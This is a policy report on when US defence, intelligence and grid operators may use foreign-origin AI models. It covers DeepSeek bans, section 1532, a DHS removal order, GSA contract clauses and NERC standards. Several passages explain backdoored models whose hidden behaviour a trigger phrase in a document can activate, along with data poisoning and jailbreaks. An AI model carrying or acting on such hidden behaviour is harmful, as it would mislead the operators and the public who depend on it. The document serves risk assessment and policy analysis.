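# When defence, intelligence and critical-infrastructure users may adopt a foreign-origin AI model

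## What is a foreign-origin AI model, and why does its origin matter?

The AI models that now write text and computer code are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model responds to a user. A developer sets the weights by training the model. Software runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Further training on smaller, chosen sets of material shapes how the model answers questions, which requests it refuses and how it operates other software. Programmers do not write this behaviour line by line, so nobody can check it by reading code.

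A foreign-origin model is one whose developer is based in a different country from the user, or answers to people there. Models that others adapt from it also count. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is a foreign-origin model for the US Army, as OpenAI's GPT is for the French army. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese models and American users, partly because Chinese companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download.

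A model's origin matters largely because engineers cannot establish what a model will do by examining its weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that current models regularly exceed tens of billions of weights, and argues that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. Users therefore have to infer what they cannot establish about a model from what they know of its maker.

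### How a foreign model reaches its user

Suppose engineers at an electricity grid operator want a model to summarise fault reports from substations. If they use a hosted service, which runs on the developer's or another firm's servers, each request sends the reports to those servers. Programs usually send such requests through an application programming interface (API). Fedasiuk notes that a single API call transmits the question, relevant background data and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the servers are in China, information about the grid's weak points accumulates there.

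The engineers could instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on their own computers. The fault reports then stay with the operator, and the developer may never learn that the operator exists. Airbnb does roughly this. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States and has paid nothing to any Chinese developer. But the summaries still come from weights that the operator did not see being made. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release code, training data and weights, from open-weight models, whose developers release only the weights. Most models that people call "open" are only open-weight.

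Or the operator could buy maintenance software from a local firm that built its assistant by training a foreign model further. Engineers call the result a derivative. The operator signs its contract with the local firm and sends its data there, and it may not know that the assistant is based on a foreign model. Any unwanted behaviour in the original weights may have survived the extra training. If something goes wrong, the operator depends on the firm to fix it, but the firm did not make the original model and may understand it little better than the operator does.

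### Three different harms

Public argument about foreign models tends to conflate three harms that need different remedies. The user's data may reach a foreign state. The model may act against its user, for example by omitting a certain kind of fault from its summaries or by writing code with a deliberate weakness. Or the developer or its government may cut off supply by withdrawing the service, the updates or the licence.

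Running open weights on isolated computers solves most of the data problem. Even critics of Chinese models accept a weaker version of this point. In a joint November 2026 report urging American businesses away from such models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party acknowledged, according to IANS, that a company that keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China. Data could still escape from an isolated system if code the model wrote later runs on a machine with an outside connection, or if staff give the model tools that reach the internet.

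Isolating a model from outside networks does very little to protect users if the model acts against them. A misleading summary is just as harmful when the model is offline. Isolation stops an outsider from sending the model a signal directly, but a phrase in a document that the operator gives the model could still trigger a backdoor.

The supply problem also depends on how the user gets the model. A developer can quickly switch off a hosted service, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. However, the user of a downloaded copy can lose the next version, security fixes and the right to use later releases on the old terms. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and cited reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Replacing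 a model can also be slow. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

### The developer's legal position

Stolen data and planted behaviour, the two harms that involve hostile intent, both become more likely if a government can order a developer to help. For Chinese developers, the argument usually starts from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 10 covers work abroad as well as at home. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

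Lawyers and officials disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law compels people to do. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads it as a move from defence to offence, because earlier Chinese laws obliged people to help stop foreign spies and this one obliges them to help China's own. Tanner found no article that explicitly allows anyone to refuse and no definition of "intelligence" or "obstruct", so it is unclear whether simply refusing is punishable.

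Chinese companies and officials have argued for a much narrower reading. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes the telecommunications company Huawei's reply after Australia shut it out of its 5G networks in 2018, which was that Chinese law gives the government no authority to compel telecommunications firms to install backdoors. The Financial Times reported that Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Huawei also submitted a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US telecommunications regulator.

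The text gives the narrower reading some support. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of organisations. Under Article 11, the information agencies should collect concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. No article mentions altering a product. Still, "support, assist and cooperate" is broad, and the drafting history does not settle which reading is correct. An earlier draft explicitly included enterprises among those with a duty to help, while the final version refers only to "organisations". Tanner treats the change as a softening. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish brief on the law, interprets it as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organisation. It also argues that the duty can extend to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies.

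The law's wording may matter less than the dispute suggests. Carlsson argues that the law confirmed an existing practice, which rests on the power of the party-state and would continue without any statute. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, similarly finds it "inconceivable" that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request in a matter the government regards as national security, because no independent court would back the company. Williams also thinks American debate has overstated the party's control, since many actions of Chinese firms are not part of any government plan and the government does not have unlimited live access to every company's data.

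A Chinese developer cannot credibly promise to refuse its government, but that is not evidence that the government has demanded anything. This matters more for hosted services than for downloaded weights. The company hosting a model already holds users' records, so a demand for them could lead directly to harm. To exploit downloaded weights, an intelligence service would have to insert hidden behaviour before release, ensure that it survives the rest of training, and hope that the right user adopts the model. That seems considerably harder, though far from impossible.

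The same reasoning applies to countries other than China. In 2018 Australia's government referred to vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" in conflict with Australian law, without naming a country or company. Any state could apply that test to any supplier. A European ministry considering an American hosted service faces a similar question, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can oblige American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Tanner stresses that the US differs from China in that companies have repeatedly challenged US intelligence requests in federal court. Choosing a domestic developer does not always avoid the problem. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals employed by American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence services.

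### Why provenance is often unclear

All of this assumes that the user knows who made the model. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, what data and code they used, and what anyone has done to it since. For many models, that record has large gaps.

Renaming can hide a model's foreign origin. In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, confirmed that its new Composer 2 model was derived from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain them. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model came from the Kimi base, but that figure doesn't show how much of Kimi's learned behaviour survived. Cursor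 also built the successor, Composer 2.5, on Kimi weights, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A firm can put any of them into a product under a new name, perhaps with no such references for users to find.

Training data is the other large gap. When a developer releases only weights, users must take its account of the data on trust, and in September 2026 three US agencies gave a reason to doubt some of those accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies found that since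 at least late 2024 the six companies had drawn billions of word fragments from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They regard distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way.

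The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not say that Beijing ordered it. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Murky training data is not unique to Chinese models. As CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, distillation is common in legitimate work, and American developers also face lawsuits over what they trained on.

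Distillation means that part of a model's behaviour comes from a source that its documentation may not mention, though it is not a sign of a backdoor. The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the collected data less valuable. If companies follow this advice, some Chinese models will have learned from material that an American company deliberately degraded, and later users will have no way to tell which ones.

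### Why some users need more evidence

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. The stated use matters because evidence that suffices for drafting press releases may fall far short for controlling a power station. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about a model that remains after all available tests and safeguards. Every model has some, including domestic ones, so Williams describes security as a matter of how much risk a state will tolerate rather than as all or nothing.

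Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and operators of essential services can usually tolerate less risk than an ordinary firm. Airbnb uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A bad summary probably leads to a complaint or a refund, and the company can notice repeated errors and correct them. Errors in military targeting or in the control of a power grid may be impossible to undo. Williams argues that when AI helps with functions such as military targeting or defending government networks, its vulnerabilities become national security risks in their own right.

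Defence, intelligence and critical-infrastructure users are also the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to target, so a good track record is weaker evidence that a model is safe for them. Accidental faults tend to show up in ordinary use, so a year without trouble is decent evidence about the next year. But a fault that someone planted for use in a crisis would cause no trouble until then. These users therefore want evidence about how a model was made as well as how it has performed, and evidence about how it was made is scarce for most foreign-origin models.

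## What do US defence, intelligence and civilian rules forbid?

US rules deal with this shortage of evidence mainly by naming suppliers. Congress wrote one ban for the Department of Defense and its contractors and another for the intelligence agencies, and in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an older supply-chain law to impose a third on civilian agencies. All three name DeepSeek but treat other Chinese developers much more loosely. No single law covers the whole federal government, and none of the three bans binds a private company that does no federal work.

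### Section 1532 and the Pentagon

The defence ban is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. It became law in December 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, has two tiers, one with much more legal force than the other.

The strict tier applies to "covered artificial intelligence", which means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that finances DeepSeek. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a direct or indirect stake of at least 20 percent. "Successor" AI is covered too, so the ban would still apply if DeepSeek renamed its next model. The Secretary of Defense had until mid-January 2026, 30 days after enactment, to require the exclusion and removal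 of covered AI from the department's systems and devices.

The section does not define "successor", so it is unclear whether the ban covers derivatives. Suppose an American firm trains DeepSeek's weights further and sells the result under its own name. The Pentagon could argue that DeepSeek still developed the model, or that it is a successor to one of DeepSeek's. The firm could reply that it is now the developer. A cautious contractor would assume that the ban applies. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its R1 model. On a plain reading, the Llama versions are also covered AI because DeepSeek developed them, even though the underlying model is American.

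The looser tier concerns "covered artificial intelligence companies". A company that produces or provides AI models or applications falls into it by meeting any one of these conditions:

- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's export-control and sanctions lists, or on the "1260H list", the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- It is domiciled in a covered nation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives these as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
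- It is under "unmitigated foreign ownership, control, or influence" by a covered nation, as the Secretary determines under the programme that vets firms for classified work.

Almost every Chinese AI developer meets the second condition. For these companies, the Secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance, within the same 30 days, to exclude the AI of any that the Secretary judged a risk to national security. The Secretary could have complied by considering the matter and issuing nothing. The Congressional Research Service's brief summary of section 1532 describes it as prohibiting systems from covered nations in general, which makes exclusion sound mandatory for these companies too, but the text does not support that reading.

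The same two tiers apply to contractors. They may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department, and this includes their internal tools. An engineer who uses a DeepSeek model to help write code for an Army contract breaks the rule even if the Army never sees the model, but may use it on a commercial job. The ban covers AI from companies in the looser tier only if the Secretary has issued the guidance.

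The Secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case, on four grounds: scientifically valid research; evaluation, training, testing or analysis for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activity; and "mission critical functions". The last is broad enough to cover much of what a defence ministry does. A Secretary who grants a waiver must take the steps he or she thinks necessary to reduce the risk. The section sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about them.

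Congress was much stricter about telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE than about DeepSeek models. Its ban on that equipment in nuclear deterrence and homeland defence can be waived only once, for up to one year. The Secretary must also certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a Pentagon procurement memo. Section 1532, by contrast, lets an official keep using a DeepSeek model indefinitely if the Secretary is persuaded that a mission depends on it.

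### Whether the ban catches Qwen

Section 1532 does not name Alibaba, so Qwen is not covered AI. But Alibaba is a covered AI company because the Pentagon has placed it on the 1260H list. Section 1532 therefore requires defence users and their contractors to give up Qwen only if the Secretary has issued guidance against it. The section does not require the Secretary to publish such guidance, or a decision not to issue it, so a contractor who wants to use Qwen would have to ask the contracting officer.

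Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in northern California in 2026. The Pentagon is barred by law from contracting with firms whose lobbyists also lobby for a company on its list of Chinese military companies. On 5 July the court temporarily suspended that law as it applies to Alibaba. The suspension lasts until the court rules on Alibaba's request for an injunction, or until 60 days after the hearing on it, whichever comes first. Under the Department of War memo, contracting officers must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose. The order left Alibaba on the list, so it did not change Qwen's position under section 1532.

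The listing also matters under section 805 of the fiscal 2024 defence act, which has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From June 2027, it will also restrict purchases of their goods and services through intermediaries. Neither rule is well suited to open weights. A contractor who downloads Qwen for free buys nothing from Alibaba, and it's unclear whether a product containing Qwen would count as including Alibaba's goods. For now, the Pentagon's legal restrictions on Qwen, the most widely adapted family of Chinese models, are much weaker than those on DeepSeek.

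### Intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same act instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek, or its successors, from intelligence agencies' systems and related systems. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, the section has no tier of covered companies like the one in section 1532, so it looks like a ban on one developer.

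Neither of the two neighbouring sections makes a model's country of origin the deciding factor. Section 6603 covers the use of publicly available models, which would include downloaded weights, in classified settings. It calls for testing standards that measure qualities such as performance, safety and trustworthiness in common uses. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, including through the supply chain. An intelligence agency that wants to run a Chinese model other than DeepSeek would therefore mainly follow testing policy, unless a separate order excludes the supplier.

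### How an exclusion and removal order comes about

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the executive branch order bans on suppliers from any country without a new statute. The act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from the Pentagon, DHS, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies.

Under the council's rules, published in the eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), the council can open an evaluation on its own initiative, at the written request of an agency head, or on information from anyone it finds credible, including a private company. A supplier's competitor could therefore prompt an evaluation.

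The council then weighs factors including what the product does, what data it can reach, the setting in which agencies use it, the integrity of the process that produced it, and the consequences for government missions. The rules cover foreign control in the most detail. The council may consider whether the US has identified the supplier's country as an adversary, where the supplier does its research and manufacturing, its staff's personal ties to a foreign government, and the laws of the countries where it operates. The rules' definition of supply chain risk covers both data theft and hidden behaviour, including the risk that someone may "maliciously introduce unwanted functionality". The rules do not require the council to test the product.

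If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days under the statute to argue against the recommendation. The council does not release the recommendation to anyone else outside the government before an order is issued, so the public may not know about it. The recommendation then goes to the officials who can issue orders. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts, DHS can issue them for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. If all three act together, the order covers the whole government.

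An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product, while a removal order makes them take it off their systems. The difference matters for open-weight models because an agency can download one without buying anything, so a ban on purchases alone would not cover it. A supplier challenging an order must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The court reviews the decision much as it would any other agency action, so it would not normally assess for itself whether the product is dangerous.

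The first public order under the act came on 15 September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from intelligence agencies and from contracts involving the most closely held intelligence systems. An order written for intelligence users can quickly spread to ordinary ones. Three days after this one, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, told companies on its general supply contracts that the order would apply to them too.

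Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must check the government's procurement website for new orders at least every three months, make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have used or supplied a banned product, and report it if they have. The FAR's *FASCSA orders* (2026), part of the federal procurement rules, adds that some orders never appear on that website and bind a contractor only if the agency names them when it invites bids.

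The Pentagon also has its own power to exclude suppliers from national security systems, which include weapons, command systems and intelligence work but not routine payroll and logistics. The Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can use this power after the Pentagon's intelligence chief assesses the risk. The Department of War's memo requires the official to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to notify Congress. The supplier does not have to be foreign either, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

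### The DeepSeek order

DHS signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October, as Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also reports. *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small news site, quotes the order at length. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and either remove their products immediately or seek an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or systems that hold compartmented intelligence. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

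Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's servers and apps. The servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Users who open an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service hand over personal information, and the service may also track and "digitally fingerprint" them. Prompts entered in DeepSeek's apps may send sensitive data to China and produce "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. DHS also cites outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are reasonable grounds for keeping officials off DeepSeek's own service, but none of them applies to an agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own isolated computers.

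Only one of the stated risks that Bot Mutiny reports concerns the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS presents this as a possibility and does not say there that anyone has found malware in a DeepSeek model. The footnotes that Bot Mutiny describes refer to DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional report and an analysis of the iPhone app. Some file formats for weights can carry ordinary malicious code, which engineers can look for or avoid by using safer formats. But the main worry is that someone has trained the model to give bad answers in certain circumstances. "Malware" is an awkward word for this, because such a model contains no malicious code of that kind and a malware scan would find nothing.

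DHS could still have good reasons for a total ban. It says it acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which may include classified material. A blanket rule is also far easier to enforce than one that allows only some ways of running DeepSeek. But the published grounds, while strong against the hosted service, mostly establish only that nobody can rule out the danger from locally run weights.

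The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase for which Bot Mutiny reports no definition. The phrase surely includes a commercial chatbot that passes questions to DeepSeek's servers. It probably includes an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre, and a derivative of those weights under a new name. Less clear cases include a model that a developer trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs or with DeepSeek's published code for training models more cheaply, and a payroll program that contains no AI but that a software firm wrote with DeepSeek's help. Each was arguably "developed using" something of DeepSeek's. If the order covers them all, agencies would need to know how nearly all their software was developed, which they do not. A sensible reading would cover only products that contain DeepSeek's weights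 or weights derived from them, or that send data to DeepSeek, and DHS may well intend something like that.

An agency can request an exception in writing to keep a product within 60 days of the order being issued. It must offer a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and describe other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian networks, then approves or rejects the request. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. Counted from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor whose product contains DeepSeek may have learned of it too late to ask its agency to seek an exception.

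Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, add controls against data leaving their systems, and flag unusual activity. These measures suit the risk to data but would do little to reveal a model that gave wrong answers without obvious signs of error.

### Conditions in civilian contracts

The DeepSeek order bans one supplier, while GSA has tried to write general conditions into AI contracts. Its drafts show how hard it is to decide which foreign connections matter.

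GSA's March 2026 draft prohibited foreign AI, including components that non-US entities had made or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned that the ban would extend to open-source model components of foreign origin. The draft would have barred French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. In June GSA proposed a narrower rule. According to Holland & Knight (2026), contractors would have had to "maximize use" of models whose developers and operators were incorporated in the US and could not be compelled by any foreign government to disclose the models' data. The June draft would have barred entities under the direction or control of an adversary government from developing or operating the core model, but it treated incidental foreign components more leniently.

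The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, the day before DHS published its DeepSeek order. It applies when the government buys AI and normally does not cover tools that contractors use internally, so in this respect it is narrower than section 1532. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a main contractor need not impose the clause's foreign-control terms on its suppliers for a fully open model. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which include DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best-known ones.

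This is one of the few US rules that give credit for provenance that outsiders can check. It only relieves the contractor of passing terms down, and does not certify the model as safe. To meet the definition, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the developer must publish its training, validation and testing datasets as well as the weights and code. Few makers of leading models in any country publish those datasets.

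Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, objected during the consultation to rules based on who made a model. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause partly adopts this view, because its terms now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This principle works well for preventing leaks but less well if the model itself is the danger, since a subcontractor can protect every record it receives and still supply a model that misleads the user.

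GSA also reserved the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of the government's choosing, and to suspend the model's use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. These terms concern a model's behaviour and let agencies act on bad results, but they don't specify what results a foreign model would need to be accepted.

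### Security standards for the models the Pentagon does use

Other parts of the fiscal 2026 act require the Pentagon to set security standards for AI regardless of its origin. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy for every AI system in use. The policy must address data poisoning (planting material in training data so that a model learns unwanted behaviour), counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for the department. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a review of the act's AI provisions, explains that this framework must cover insider threats and tampering as well as data poisoning. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules or take similar action, after weighing the security benefits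 against how much it would slow AI down.

Section 1533 comes closest to setting a common test. It creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The team is also to set how closely the Pentagon examines each model, based on the risk of its intended use. In principle, the framework would let the Pentagon apply different standards to a model that drafts memos and a model that chooses targets.

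Most of this is unfinished. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the assessment team, but the framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues note that a powerful system with few users could escape the requirement, even though it might do some of the most sensitive work. An update to Congress on section 1513 was due on 16 June 2026. The public cannot easily check whether the Pentagon meets such deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues found no public record of whether it had met an April deadline for a related AI committee, and the law did not require one.

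Meanwhile, the foundation for section 1513 has weakened. Congress told the Pentagon to build the new framework on its existing security standards, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect defence information. In July 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the certification scheme's next phase, due in November, which would have expanded outside assessment. Under the Department of War's memo, contracting officers rely on contractors' self-assessments, alongside the existing duty to meet baseline standards. Self-assessments provide weaker evidence about an AI supply chain than outside assessments would.

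The Pentagon's leaders also want to adopt AI quickly. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their procurement so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline passed in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. The Pentagon is therefore choosing models under pressure for speed before it has a common way to assess them.

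### Pending bills

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate in June 2025, would replace the focus on DeepSeek with a general rule. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would keep a public list of AI from developers under the control of foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use the listed AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. A developer could get off the list by showing that no adversary controls it. Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi would have been obvious candidates for the list if Congress had put this rule into the fiscal 2026 act. Congress instead chose narrower bans for defence and intelligence, and DHS's later action covered only DeepSeek.

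By July 2026, congressional committees had produced House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Basumallik and colleagues list proposals on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, competition among AI suppliers, using AI agents at scale, and autonomous weapons. They do not mention extending section 1532 to more developers. The incident-reporting proposal could still help the department judge models, because it has no track record to go on unless users report faults. The final text may differ a good deal from these versions.

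### Origin as the main test

Suppose an Army office is choosing between three tools for writing code. The first runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer with no outside connection. Section 1532 forbids it without a waiver, even if it has performed well in tests. The second runs Kimi K2.5, whose developer, Moonshot, is subject to the same intelligence law as DeepSeek. Section 1532 does not bar that model unless the Secretary has issued guidance. The third is Composer 2, Cursor's American derivative of Kimi, which neither tier of section 1532 clearly covers. The law treats the three very differently, although nobody could say with much confidence which is most likely to contain a backdoor.

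Origin is a useful criterion partly because a contracting officer can usually find out where a company is based, which takes far less time and skill than examining billions of weights. A company's base is also hard to hide, even if its model contains a backdoor that no test detects. Where testing leaves large doubts, the supplier's incentives and legal position are relevant evidence. The weakness of the current rules lies more in how they apply the criterion than in the criterion itself. They single out DeepSeek, mostly for reasons that would apply equally to any Chinese hosted service, and they contain little about derivative models, through which foreign weights can enter an American product without the buyer's knowledge.

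A model's behaviour plays a mainly secondary role in these rules. It can be a reason for a research waiver, GSA has the right to assess it, and it is part of a Pentagon framework that is not yet due. None of these provisions sets a test result that would permit the use of a foreign model.

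## What rules apply to critical-infrastructure operators?

Private companies own most American power plants, pipelines and telephone networks, and cities run many of the water systems. The federal bans on DeepSeek do not bind these operators unless they do federal work. A utility that supplies an Army base under a defence contract, for example, may not use DeepSeek for that work. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network, is by contrast part of a federal department.

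For everyone else, the rules depend heavily on what the model does. Suppose a grid operator builds two tools from Qwen's downloaded weights and runs both on its own computers. One summarises maintenance logs for engineers, where an error might delay a repair. The other decides which of the network's breakers (large switches) should be open or closed, and sends them the commands. An error there could black out a city, or put current through a line that someone is repairing.

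### The electricity supply-chain standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and power companies that break them can face fines. The standard on suppliers is CIP-013. Its first version, NERC's *Reliability Standards CIP-013-1*, requires each company to have a written plan for identifying and assessing the security risks of vendors' products when it buys and installs them.

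The plan only has to cover computer systems with a high or medium potential impact on the grid. NERC's definitions also leave out equipment whose failure or misuse would not affect the grid within 15 minutes. The breaker model could easily affect the grid in that time, so CIP-013 applies to it if the breakers are important enough. The log model runs on an office network and would not affect the grid that quickly, so the plan does not have to cover it.

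It is less clear whether the standard covers a model that the operator downloaded for free. CIP-013 concerns vendors, which it defines as parties the company has a contract with, and Alibaba has sold this operator nothing. NERC's *Frequently Asked Questions Supply Chain* (2021) advises companies to assess any open-source software they install on covered systems, even if it has no vendor. The advice is sensible but not legally binding. NERC suggests researching the download site and verifying the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the operator has the weights Alibaba published, but it can't show what Alibaba trained them to do.

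An operator that identifies a risk can still go ahead. NERC expects it to take some step to reduce the risk, and considers accepting the risk adequate only if no reasonable step is available. So the operator could lawfully let Qwen control circuit breakers if it documented the risk and the safeguards.

In Order No. 912, published in the Federal Register (2025), FERC said that operators should consider a vendor's location but declined to restrict vendors by country "at this time". It acknowledged that some foreign suppliers may be subject to laws that compel them to embed spyware in their products, and that a component's origin may be obscured. An advocacy group, Secure the Grid, asked FERC to require testing of imported equipment, particularly from China, partly because of concerns about backdoors. FERC found this request outside the scope of the proceeding.

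FERC also dropped its proposal to make operators check that the information vendors give them is complete and accurate. This matters a good deal for derivatives of foreign models, because an operator need not verify a software firm's claim that its assistant runs on an American model.

Order 912 requires NERC to write stricter standards by the first half of 2027. Operators will have to reassess vendors periodically and to document, track and respond to every risk they identify. The rules will also cover other devices on the same protected network as important control systems, so they would apply to the log model if the operator moved it there. A first draft, CIP-013-4, was out for comment by mid-2026, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*.

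The new version may not bind anyone for years. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve a different set of revisions, on virtual machines, which take effect in April 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). Chinese developers will probably release several generations of models during a wait that long.

### Texas

Some states have their own rules, which can bind private companies directly. Texas's 2021 Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, for example, forbids businesses to make agreements that would give certain foreign companies direct or remote access to, or control of, critical infrastructure in the state. The ban covers companies based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or controlled by owners from those countries. The governor can add other countries. Under the act, critical infrastructure includes the electric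 grid, water treatment, communications and cybersecurity systems.

The act suits hosted services much better than downloaded weights. If an operator connected its breakers to a model on Alibaba's servers, it would give Alibaba remote control of part of the grid, which the legislature wanted to prevent. An operator that downloads Qwen accepts a licence, which is arguably an agreement, but the licence gives Alibaba no access to the operator's computers. A backdoor could still give an outsider some influence over the breakers, but the operator would not have granted it under any agreement. The act applies to a private business only if the business knows about the other company's foreign ties, so an operator that unknowingly bought a model derived from Qwen would probably not have broken the act.

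### The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology

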